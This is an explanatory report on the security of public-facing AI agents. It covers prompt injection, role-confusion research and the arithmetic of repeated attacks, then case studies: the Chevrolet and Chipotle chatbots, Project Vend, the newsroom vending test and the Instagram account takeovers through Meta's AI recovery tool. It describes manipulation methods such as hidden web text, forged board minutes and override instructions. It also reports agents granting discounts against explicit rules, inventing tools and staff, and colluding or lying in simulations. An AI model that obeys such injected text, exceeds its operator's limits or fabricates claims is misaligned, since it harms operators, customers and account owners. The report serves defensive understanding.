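# Running AI agents that the public can talk to and try to manipulate

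## What changes when anyone can talk to an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, so it can act as well as answer. A language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The tools are ordinary programs, such as an order database, a payment system or an email server. Companies now put agents on their websites, phone lines and social media accounts, where strangers can reach them at any hour, often without logging in. Most of these strangers want a parcel traced or a bill explained. A few want to make the agent misbehave, and they are worth planning for because the agent has permissions they don't have.

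The word "agent" has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, uses it for a system that pursues a goal on a user's behalf using external tools. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) gives a stricter definition, in which an agent takes in input from its surroundings, keeps track of a conversation over several turns, plans and carries out sequences of actions, and changes something outside itself. A shop's support agent that can look up and refund orders meets both definitions.

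### One support request, step by step

Suppose a customer tells an online shop's AI agent that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The shop is the operator, the company or person who deploys the agent, sets its instructions and is responsible for it. The shop has already written a system prompt, the standing instructions that its software places before every conversation. In it, the shop might tell the model to discuss only orders and deliveries, and to grant refunds under £50 within thirty days. The software also sends the model a list of tools, in this case one to look up orders and one to pay refunds. The customer's words follow as the user message.

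The model's first output is a tool call, a structured request that names the look-up tool and the order number. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, writes in *How tool use works*, its documentation for programmers, that "the model never runs anything on its own". The shop's code reads the request, queries the shop's database, and sends the result back to the model with the whole conversation so far. The model then outputs a second tool call, for a refund of £32. The code pays the refund and returns a confirmation, and the model writes the reply that the customer sees. The loop ends when an output contains no tool call.

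These round trips matter for security because ordinary code handles the model's request before any money moves. The code can compare the order's owner with the account that logged in, or reject any refund above £50 whatever the model has written, but it may do neither. If the £50 limit exists only as a sentence in the system prompt, it is just one of the pieces of text that influence what the model writes next. The model also reads any text in the order record, such as a delivery note that a courier typed.

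Without tools, the worst this shop's chatbot could do is write something false or offensive. Chu argues that filters on input and output are enough for a model with neither memory nor tools. That overstates how well filters work, but the contrast with agents holds. An agent can cause harm by combining actions that the operator allowed individually. Looking up a customer's address and sending an email are each harmless on their own, but an agent that can do both could email the address to a stranger.

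### The parties and the places

The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility for an agent's security among five parties.

| Party | In the kettle case | Role in the Forum's division |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company that trained the model | Anticipate how others will deploy the model; defend it against injected instructions and corrupted memory |
| Operator (the Forum's "deployer") | The shop | Restrict the agent's access, validate inputs and outputs, watch for anomalies, keep logs |
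| Tool and harness providers | Suppliers of the payment connector and of the software that runs the loop | Supply components that developers and operators build in |
| Outside services | The courier's website | Detect, where they can, how much authority an agent has |
| User | The customer | Choose what to use the agent for; grant and revoke permissions |

The last row fits a personal assistant better than a support desk. Somebody who installs an email agent decides which mailbox it may open, but the shop sets all the permissions for the agent that the kettle customer talks to, and that customer may be hostile. Some standard advice is therefore less useful for a support desk. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* tells developers to have end users confirm every operation of certain tools. This protects users when their own agent does something they didn't want, but it gives no protection when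 the person confirming a refund is the customer who wants it and doesn't deserve it.

One further party matters for attacks. A third party is someone who never talks to the agent but wrote text that it reads, such as the courier, a product reviewer or the sender of an email. (The Forum uses the phrase for the outside services in the table.)

Support chat is the most familiar setting. Shops also use agents to recommend and compare goods. Amazon said that more than 300 million shoppers consulted its assistant Rufus in 2025, according to The Daily Upside's *Amazon Retires Shopping Chatbot Rufus, Handing Role to Alexa Instead*. On a phone line, the agent works from speech, and the caller may have no other way to reach the business. Brinsa (2026), in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, describes a public comment on New York City's proposed customer-service rules in which an anonymous resident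 reported yelling at a pharmacy's AI phone system for more than four minutes just to leave a message. Any check that an operator adds against attackers will also affect callers like that one. In a group chat, people with different rights share one agent and one conversation. On a social network, the agent reads strangers' posts and answers in public, so users and third parties are harder to tell apart.

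### Who attacks, and what they want

Many of the best-known cases began as jokes or complaints. CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) describes how Chris Bakke got a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot to agree to sell a car for $1 in December 2023. The dealership did not honour the sale. The paper also describes how Ashley Beauchamp, who could not easily reach a human at the delivery firm DPD in January 2024, got its chatbot to swear and write a poem about how bad the company was. Both men wanted an audience, and the operators suffered mainly embarrassment.

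Other people want free computing. Every reply costs the operator money, and a general-purpose model deployed to take restaurant orders can also write software. In March 2026 people found that the restaurant chain Chipotle's support agent would answer programming questions. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* describes how the developer Maksim Soltan then turned the service behind the agent into a free source of model output for other programs, and how Rob Dezendorf connected it to a coding tool. Dezendorf told Gizmodo that it had started as a joke, and attributed the enthusiasm for it to the price of AI coding tools. Chipotle changed its product to block this use. The law may do little to deter it. One attorney consulted by Gizmodo compared the conduct to taking too many free samples at a supermarket. A law professor saw more risk in Dezendorf's published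 guide to doing the same with other companies' chatbots.

A determined visitor can also get past an instruction to stay on topic. *Váš firemní chatbot může pracovat pro hackery*, an article by Brejlová on the Czech news site Lupa, reports that the security researcher Chema Alonso demonstrated this on a comics shop's chatbot. The chatbot refused a plain request for programming help but complied with a reworded one, because nothing checked whether the answer was about comics.

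Fraudsters want refunds, goods or the use of a company's good name. Data thieves want customer records, which Brejlová notes they can get only if the operator has given the agent access to internal systems. Account thieves, such as those behind the Instagram takeovers, want the agent to treat them as someone else.

Researchers look for the same weaknesses to report them. *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026) describes how Inti De Ceukelaire spent a few weekends testing customer-service chatbots and earned over $50,000 in bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay for reports of security flaws. Many chatbots offer to email users a copy of the conversation. De Ceukelaire found that some did not properly check who was asking, so he could make the company's own mailbox send a phishing message to somebody else. Journalists also run tests. In December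 2024, The Guardian showed that invisible text on a web page could make OpenAI's ChatGPT search tool give a product a favourable verdict despite negative reviews.

### Injection and jailbreaks

Direct prompt injection is a user's message written to override the operator's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the instructions in content that the agent reads while working, such as a web page, a document or the courier's note, so the attacker doesn't need to open the chat window. The Guardian's hidden text was an indirect prompt injection.

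A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. It goes against the developer's rules, whereas injection goes against the wishes of the operator or the user. One message can do both, and the press often uses the terms interchangeably. Chipotle's agent answered a programming question, which no developer trains a model to refuse, so the episode was not a jailbreak by this definition, although CX Foundation calls it a benevolent example of one. The model answers such questions every day elsewhere, and Chipotle had failed to rule them out.

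### One stream of text

Before each output, the operator's software joins the system prompt, the conversation and any tool results into a single sequence of tokens. Markers label each part as coming from the operator, the user, a tool or the model itself. Developers train their models to give some of these roles priority over others. In its guidance, OpenAI ranks the operator's messages above the user's, so it warns against pasting untrusted text into the operator's messages. But models only tend to follow the ranking because they were trained to, and no mechanism enforces it.

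*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why prompt injection is hard to prevent by comparing it with an older attack. In SQL injection, someone types database commands into a web form, and a careless program passes them to the database, which runs them. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the typed data to the database separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. Language models don't allow that separation. A model computes the most likely next token from all the text so far, and instructions differ from data only in their content. David C gives the example of a recruiter's model that scores CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate.

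The role markers might still work if models attended to them closely, but *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that writing style outweighed the markers in a test. The researchers trained small classifiers to read, from a model's internal activity, which role the model attributes to a token. They used identical web text under different role markers, so the classifiers could learn only what the markers contribute. They then applied the classifiers to an ordinary conversation about gardening. Passages of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85%, and with 83% after the researchers removed all the markers. When they marked the entire conversation as coming from the user, the same passages still scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text.

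This matters for indirect injection, because whoever writes a web page chooses its style. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 2% where their classifiers measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where they measured the most. The correlation alone does not prove that role confusion caused the leaks, but such a steady rise would be hard to explain if models tracked who wrote what.

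Security engineers have long called the resulting problem a confused deputy, meaning a program with wide permissions that someone induces to use them on behalf of a person who lacks them. The transcript feature that De Ceukelaire tested is a small example, because it let a stranger send mail from the company's own address, which only the company may do. Engineers can normally fix a confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone will fix them completely. An operator should therefore take the worst case to be whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

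### The arithmetic of exposure

Better training does make attacks rarer. How rare they need to be depends on how many people try.

Let p be the probability that a single attempt succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next, the probabilities multiply, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

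1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent withstands 999 of every 1,000 attempts to manipulate it, each attempt has a p = 0.1% chance of success. The probability that 10,000 attempts all fail is 0.999 to the power 10,000, or about 0.000045. The chance of at least one success is therefore over 99.99%, and the expected number of successes is ten. The chance of at least one success reaches 50% after 693 attempts.

| Success per attempt (p) | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
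|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63.4% | 99.996% | over 99.999% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63.2% | 99.995% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |

Figures in the table repeat because, for small p, the result depends almost entirely on the product of n and p. A model ten times as robust therefore gives the same protection against ten times as many attempts. To keep the chance of any success below 1% over 10,000 attempts, an operator would need p of about one in a million.

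Here n counts only hostile attempts, but a large service soon receives many of them. If one in 100,000 of Rufus's 300 million shoppers had tried a single attack, there would have been 3,000 attempts and, at p = 0.1%, a 95% chance that at least one succeeded. Measured values of p are mostly higher than that. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. The attackers could see the full conversation, which most real attackers can't. They succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model.

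Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the risk. It is reasonably accurate over a few attempts. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a document of test results released with the model, reports that attackers broke the related Claude Opus 5 in 0.4% of single attempts, 3.6% of the time within ten attempts and 4.8% within fifteen. The formula predicts 3.9% for ten attempts and 5.8% for fifteen. The rates for Fable 5.1 were lower, at 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0%.

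The average success rate per attempt can be a poor guide to how many tasks an attacker will compromise over many attempts, because some tasks are more vulnerable than others. The testing company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker 200 times on each of 40 coding tasks, and 9.26% of the attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 without its additional injection detectors. If every task had been equally vulnerable, each would have had about a four in a billion chance of surviving all 200 attempts, but nine of the 40 did. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, shows the same pattern when it operates a computer's graphical interface. VentureBeat reports a success rate of 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, where equal vulnerability would give practically 100%. In a constrained coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts.

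This average mixes easy targets with hard ones. If half the tasks were unbreakable and the other half broke 18.5% of the time, the average would still be about 9.26%, but no number of attempts would break more than half the tasks. For a given average, uneven vulnerability always lowers the chance that repeated attempts will break a randomly chosen task. This is only limited reassurance for operators, because attackers can look for a weak task and keep attacking it.

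Other kinds of dependence help the attacker. People learn from failed attempts, so p can rise as they keep trying, and methods that work spread. Dezendorf's guide invited others to repeat the Chipotle trick elsewhere. In the competition, attacks that had beaten the most robust models also worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send one malicious email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every susceptible agent that summarises it. Attempts that share a method tend to succeed or fail together, so a long quiet period is weak evidence of safety. But repeated attempts also give the operator more chances to notice the attacker and shut them out.

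### Four safeguards and two kinds of control

The formula suggests where an operator can intervene. Input screening checks messages and documents before the model acts on them, which lowers p. Output moderation checks what the model has written before anyone sees it, and can stop an attack that the model did not resist. Scope restriction limits the topics, data and actions open to the agent, which limits the damage a successful attack can do. A rate limit caps how much one identity can request or spend in a given time, which holds down n.

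An operator can build two kinds of safeguard. A deterministic check is a rule that ordinary code enforces, such as the £50 ceiling in the shop's refund program, and no wording can change it. A probabilistic control makes a bad outcome less likely but still possible. The usual example is a classifier, a model that sorts text into classes such as "attack" and "harmless". Classifiers make some errors, so here too repeated attempts make it more likely that an attack gets through.

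The Frontier Model Forum sorts controls by the layer of the agent where they sit:

- **The model.** Developers train it to resist injection and to rank instructions by their source. The result is probabilistic.
- **The surrounding system.** Deterministic controls decide which files and networks the agent can reach, and classifiers look for attacks in what goes in and what comes out.
- **The harness.** This is the software that runs the loop and manages prompts and memory. Every action passes through it, which makes it a natural place to log, verify and block.
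- **The tools.** Some developers route outside tools through a vetted directory, and an operator can try others in isolation before giving them real data.

The same injected instruction can have very different results depending on these layers. It may achieve little in an agent with narrow permissions, but in one with stored passwords and free access to files, it can expose all of them. The Forum therefore advises against relying on detection alone and recommends deterministic limits outside the model's reasoning. It also accepts that such limits alone may not strike the right balance between security and usefulness. For example, a £50 ceiling in code will stop a £5,000 refund however persuasive the message, but it will still allow a £49 refund to a customer who lies.

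## How do customers talk an agent into bad deals and false promises?

A customer needs no technical skill to lie to a shop's agent, for example by claiming that a kettle is broken. The agent can look up the order but can't inspect the kettle, so it has to rely on what the customer says.

Customers attempt this kind of persuasion in a few common ways. They can invent authority, for example by claiming that a manager has already approved the refund. They can appeal to sympathy by saying the kettle was a present for a sick relative, or misstate the policy by insisting that the limit is £80. They can also keep asking, since after each refusal they only have to send another message. None of these messages has to tell the model to ignore its instructions, so a filter that looks for injected commands may miss them.

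### Two early cases

Chris Bakke used a cruder method on the Chevrolet dealership's chatbot. He told it to agree with whatever a customer said and to call each reply binding, then offered $1 for a car. Nothing checked the offer against a price list. But the chatbot could only talk, so a person at the dealership would still have had to hand over the car.

Air Canada had to pay damages for a false promise its chatbot made to a customer who wasn't trying to manipulate it. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that a passenger could buy a ticket and claim the reduced fare within 90 days. The airline's actual policy ruled out claims after travel, and it refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation.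 It held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, including what its chatbot says, and rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It also held that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The ruling doesn't bind other courts or make every chatbot promise enforceable. Moffatt won by reasonably relying on the chatbot's answer, which Bakke could hardly have claimed to do.

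### A shop run at a loss

Unlike those two chatbots, the agent in Project Vend could change prices. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop had a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the messaging service Slack. Andon's staff restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

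Anthropic reports that the customers, who were its own employees, immediately tried to make the agent, Claudius, misbehave. They persuaded it to issue numerous discount codes and lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away for free, including a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it gave staff 25% off when almost all its customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

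The same model refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. Anthropic had trained it to refuse dangerous requests, but it had no training in running a shop.

Some of the losses had little to do with persuasion. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes that it would sell for less than it paid, because it had quoted prices without doing any research. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

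Other models behaved similarly. By August 2025 Andon Labs had installed seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, and had tried six models on more than 500 users. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) calls all of the company's agents "very sycophantic" and lists discounts given against explicit instructions as a common mistake.

In the report's most expensive example, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 was selling everything for $1 as a promotion. When a customer asked to buy credit for later, it offered $50 of credit for $1. A second customer asked for a thousand of these credits. The agent first took this to mean $1,000 of credit for $1,000, but it agreed to $50,000 of credit after the customer told it to do the sum correctly. It then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he had just bought. During the same promotion, it agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. The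 customers exploited a terrible offer, but they didn't have to deceive anyone to get it. After someone questioned the promotion's finances, the agent asked Andon for guidance and cancelled orders, so most of the loss never materialized.

In another case, requiring human approval limited the damage. People posing as an Andon employee got an agent to agree to resell MacBooks for $5 each, but a person at Andon still had to approve the purchase, and the order never went through.

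False promises often came from the same readiness to please. In almost every case of deception that Andon found, an agent had invented something to satisfy a customer. One agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 described in detail a purchasing tool it didn't have. Another, running on OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-20b, answered a question about fair pricing by naming four nonexistent members of a pricing team.

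### Better tools and a manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a second phase with newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records of customers and orders, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. Its new instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product. Anthropic still did not train a model for shopkeeping, and it added no special guardrails or classifiers against manipulation.

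The business mostly stopped having loss-making weeks, and the project expanded to New York and London. Anthropic counts the mandatory procedures among the most effective changes. They raised the quoted prices and lengthened the waits, but made both more realistic.

A second agent, named Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive. It set sales targets, and Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these gave up all of the revenue, while a discount gives up only part of it. Seymour refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many, or roughly 89% of the total.

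Anthropic suspects that the shop started making money despite its chief executive. It's impossible to tell from the figures, because the models, tools and instructions were changing too. Customers had also begun to tire of asking for discounts, which may partly explain the 80% fall.

Many of those customers had moved on to other tricks. When Claudius held a vote on the new chief executive's name, one employee claimed without evidence that their whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", a suggestion from a colleague, Mihir. Claudius accepted the claim. After someone then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir himself was now chief executive, and the project's overseers had to step in. A proper count of the votes would have exposed the false claim.

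Another employee, without lying to the agents, proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until a colleague mentioned that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

### The newsroom test

Anthropic opened its vending-machine agent to outsiders in mid-November 2025, when its partner Andon set up a machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom for three weeks. The agent started with $1,000 and could make individual purchases of up to $80 on its own, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*. The Journal's Joanna Stern, who stocked the machine, described the results in an article that To Vima carried.

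The first version, which ran on Sonnet 3.7, kept to its rules while only a handful of people could message it. Then Stern opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists. One of them, Katherine Long, spent more than 140 messages persuading the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a giveaway meant to last a day. Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, then cited an invented company rule about disclosing people's identities and told the agent to stop charging, and it cut every price to zero.

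Around the same time, the agent approved buying a PlayStation 5, which costs far more than $80, as well as a live fish and several bottles of wine, and it gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red, although the journalists later returned the PlayStation.

After a week, Anthropic switched to Sonnet 4.5 and added a second agent, Seymour Cash. For a while Claudius rejected price cuts and special orders. Then Long produced a document describing the business as a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun for the Journal's staff, along with minutes of a board meeting that never took place. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's approval powers and all for-profit sales. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, which accepted it after the two discussed it, and everything became free again.

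Anthropic and Andon suggested that the agent might have failed because its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, had filled up with instructions and conversations. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the project, also told Stern that this model had fewer guardrails than the ones Anthropic's customers use. Both points make the test a poor guide to how a support desk would do, partly because a support desk can start a fresh conversation for each customer. But a fresh conversation wouldn't help the agent recognize that board minutes were forged. To do that, the agent would have needed a record of who could change its instructions, stored where customers couldn't edit it.

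### When one copy supervises another

Seymour Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, and Anthropic found that it had many of the same blind spots. Suppose one in ten persuasive messages fools an agent. If a supervisor is fooled just as often, but independently, one in a hundred will get past both. If the same messages fool both, one in ten will still get through, so the supervisor adds no protection.

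The evidence from Project Vend is closer to the second case. Seymour approved most lenient requests, missed the problem with the onion contract and accepted the forged minutes. It also got its false information about the board decision from Claudius, the agent it was supervising. Andon's founders gave an interview to Latent Space's *Reality* that covers how systems of several agents can slip back into behaving like helpful assistants.

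Seymour was still of some use as a supervisor. It refused more than a hundred requests, and Anthropic fixed some of its faults with firmer instructions. Clothius, an agent that designed and ordered custom merchandise, was more successful. Anthropic credits this partly to the clear division of work, which left Claudius to concentrate on food and drink. None of these trials compared Seymour with a supervisor built on a different model, or with one that could check claims against independent records. They show that a second copy of the same model is a weak check on persuasion, but not how much better another design would do.

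### Losses without manipulation

Andon has since moved on to larger businesses, where most of the problems have been unrelated to manipulative customers. In San Francisco it signed a three-year lease on a shop, Andon Market, and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and instructions to make a profit. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff.

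PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* describes a customer who offered to make a YouTube video about the shop and got a free sweatshirt. An NBC News reporter tried the same approach for a candle, but Luna, the AI running the shop, declined.

By September 2026 the shop's $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of running the model, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). One sweatshirt explains little of this. The reporter found no other customers there on a sunny weekday afternoon.

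Luna also lost track of rules it had written. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that an employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, while Luna issued warnings and arranged training but took no further action. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon told it to search its notes for the attendance policy. People at Andon reviewed the recommendation and dismissed the employee.

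Andon's café in Stockholm, which opened in April 2026, has struggled in similar ways. Its agent, Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, according to an Andon post quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). Mona also bought 6,000 napkins and often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to correct its mistakes. Willison objects that the suppliers never agreed to take part in an experiment, and argues that a person should approve actions that affect outsiders.

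Andon's Hanna Petersson blamed the over-ordering on the limited context window, because Mona could no longer see earlier orders once they dropped out of it. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that within about a month the café had spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, some of it on setup, and taken $5,700 in sales. Business was still poor in November, when *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) found that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days the model cost at least as much to run as the café took in.

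The two kinds of failure differ in whether the loss would have happened if every customer had been honest. The eggs, the napkins and the forgotten attendance policy would still have gone wrong, but the zero prices in the newsroom would not have happened. The $50,000 of credit falls in between, because the agent made the offer and a customer pushed it to an absurd conclusion. Better memory and record-keeping should help with the first kind, but they won't show an agent that a customer is lying.

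### What has improved

Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson is much more positive about vending machines than about shops. In June 2026 he said of the machine at Anthropic's office, "I don't actually think humans can do much better". *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a test that Andon ran before a Fortune conference, in which about 25 of the magazine's journalists asked an agent called Vendo to buy supplies for attendees. The journalists tried to break it from the start. Vendo refused to buy firearms or marijuana, and it rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper that named senior Fortune staff. But dozens of simultaneous requests overwhelmed it. It lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and then ordered everything the night before the event.

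The agent rejected the forged letter, which is an improvement on the newsroom test, where forged papers worked. But this was only one attempt, and the journalists had been asking for things that models are generally trained to refuse. A letter authorising a 20% discount would have been a closer comparison.

Newer models have also shown the opposite fault. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) describes a simulated contest in which three models ran competing vending machines for a year and could email one another. They began coordinating their prices, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it. Andon's founders have also described models lying and avoiding refunds in such contests. An operator wouldn't want a support agent to overcome its generosity this way, because it might withhold refunds that customers were owed.

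### Tests of whether agents keep to policy

These experiments can't give a failure rate because nobody counted every attempt, but benchmarks can. In *τ-bench* (2024), Yao, Shinn and colleagues gave agents tools and a written policy for a retailer or an airline, and had another language model play the customer. After each conversation, they compared the company's database with the result the policy required. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, succeeded on fewer than half the tasks. In the retail tests, it succeeded on fewer than a quarter of the tasks in all eight attempts. The simulated customers were not trying to cheat, and newer models do much better with customers like them.

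*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash and colleagues, 2025) extended the same benchmark with simulated customers who wanted something the policy forbade, such as a refund they didn't qualify for. Several models together planned how to persuade the agent, using the details of the policy. This succeeded more often than standard jailbreak prompts, emotional manipulation or coercion. The simple defences the researchers tried gave some protection, but not enough. This is awkward for companies, because the refund rules they have to publish for honest customers can also help a dishonest one prepare a story.

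### Helpfulness or missing rules?

Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's problems came from training models to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". Andon reached a similar view. The best evidence for it is that agents gave discounts even when their instructions explicitly prohibited it, so missing rules can't explain all the failures. Telling a model to stop one kind of generosity also did not make it less generous, since the discount codes returned within days, and refunds and credits rose when discounts fell.

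The other explanation is that these agents lacked the business rules and procedures that a human shopkeeper works within. This better explains why Claudius improved when it had to look up costs before quoting a price, even though nobody had retrained its model for the job. A chatbot that predates the 2026 models also offers some support for this explanation, although one negotiation proves little. In July 2024, a customer asked Nibble, a chatbot built specifically for haggling, to ignore its instructions and sell him a £940 mattress for £500. It refused and eventually settled at £870, according to Fortune (2024).

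The two explanations fit together because training for helpfulness makes a model likely to give in, and missing controls let it change a price when it does. An operator can't easily retrain the model, but it can have ordinary code reject any sale below cost, however good the customer's story. The model can still say things that aren't true, though. A minimum price would not have helped Air Canada, whose chatbot gave a grieving customer the wrong rule rather than too low a price.

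## Why should an agent not decide who a user is?

The forged board minutes in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom cost a vending machine its takings. On a support desk, a false claim about identity can make a customer lose their account, even if that customer never spoke to the agent.

Software normally makes two checks before it touches an account. Authentication establishes who is asking, for example by checking a password or a code sent to a phone the account holder registered earlier. Authorisation establishes what that person may do. In the kettle case, authentication would confirm that the person in the chat is the customer who placed the order. Authorisation would let that customer see the order and request a refund, but not see anyone else's orders. A user can pass the first check and fail the second, as when an employee signs in properly but can't approve their own expenses.

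A claim made in conversation doesn't prove a user's identity or authority. Anyone can type that they own an account, and a false claim reads the same as a true one. Supporting details add little, because usernames are public and order numbers are printed on parcels. A model that treated strange stories as suspicious would turn away honest customers with strange problems and let through thieves with ordinary stories. Claims about authority are just as unreliable. Claudius could announce that Mihir was chief executive because it relied on what people in the chat told it instead of a record of who held the job.

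Even a correct code typed into the chat may not show that the user owns the account. If a company emails a code and the user repeats it, the company learns that the user can read that mailbox. This is evidence of ownership only if the account holder had already registered the address. In 2026, thousands of Instagram users may have lost their accounts because a recovery system did not enforce this condition.

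### The Instagram takeovers

Meta had been under pressure for years to improve account recovery on Facebook and Instagram. In *Meta Account Takeovers and Lockouts* (2024), a letter published by the National Association of Attorneys General, state attorneys general told the company of a "dramatic and persistent spike" in complaints about stolen accounts. Meta reported in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) that the success rate for recovering hacked accounts had risen by more than 30%, in relative terms, that year in the US and Canada. A relative rise of 30% could mean going from 50% to 65%, and the figure doesn't measure how often the wrong person recovered an account.

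In March 2026, Meta rolled out an AI support assistant that could reset passwords and began offering it to people who couldn't log in, starting with selected cases in the US and Canada (Meta, 2026). These people are the hardest to help safely because, unlike signed-in users, they can't authenticate before asking for help, and they are asking for access to the account.

Meta explained what went wrong in letters to state attorneys general. The letter sent to Nebraska on 5 June, *Incident Notification* (2026), describes an AI-assisted recovery tool called High Touch Support. Locked-out users could ask it to email them a password reset link. The system should have rejected any address that did not match the one on the account. Because it did not check this properly, a stranger could name someone else's account, give a different address and receive the link.

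A video that the attackers released shows a slightly different sequence. According to Krebs on Security (2026), the assistant linked a new address to the account and then sent that address a one-time code, which allowed the reset. The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot* reports that TechCrunch confirmed the code had reached the mailbox in the video. The code worked, but it proved only that the attacker could read mail sent to the attacker's own address.

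The other signs of identity were weak. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* suggests that the system relied partly on the requester's apparent location, which people can disguise. Malwarebytes' *Meta's AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) reports that when the system asked for more evidence, attackers apparently got past the check with AI-generated video of the account's owner.

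Thieves took over several accounts during this period, including those of the beauty retailer Sephora and John Bentivegna, the chief master sergeant of the US Space Force. Someone also defaced the dormant Obama White House account. Meta confirmed that hack but disputed that the attackers had used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. The hackers also targeted short usernames and claimed to have stolen names with a resale value of more than half a million dollars.

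Some victims got their accounts back easily, but others found it very hard. Jane Wong, a security researcher who used to work at Meta, told Reuters it took her five to ten minutes (republished by Inside Retail as *How the Sephora Instagram hack exposed Meta’s AI weakness*). Other victims said they had no way to reach a human, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*.

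### How many accounts, and what protected the rest

Meta's entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists the breach as starting on 17 April and being discovered on 31 May, 44 days later. It lists 20,225 people as affected, including 30 in Maine.

That number is an upper bound. In the Nebraska letter, Meta says it counted users if someone had reset their password through the tool, they had no two-factor authentication, and an unauthorised person had probably entered the account. But the tool was meant for people locked out of their accounts, so some of its users were the real owners, and Meta could not always tell them apart from thieves. SecurityWeek applies the same caveat to the total of 20,225 that Meta reported to Maine. The count also excludes anyone whose password a stranger reset without then getting into the account.

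Meta's filing does not specify whether the 20,225 people were all in the United States, but the state figures suggest they were not. Maine and Nebraska together have about 1% of the US population and had 67 potentially affected users. If the rest of the country was affected at the same rate, the US total would be about 6,700, a third of the reported number. This is only a rough indication, because two small states may not be typical.

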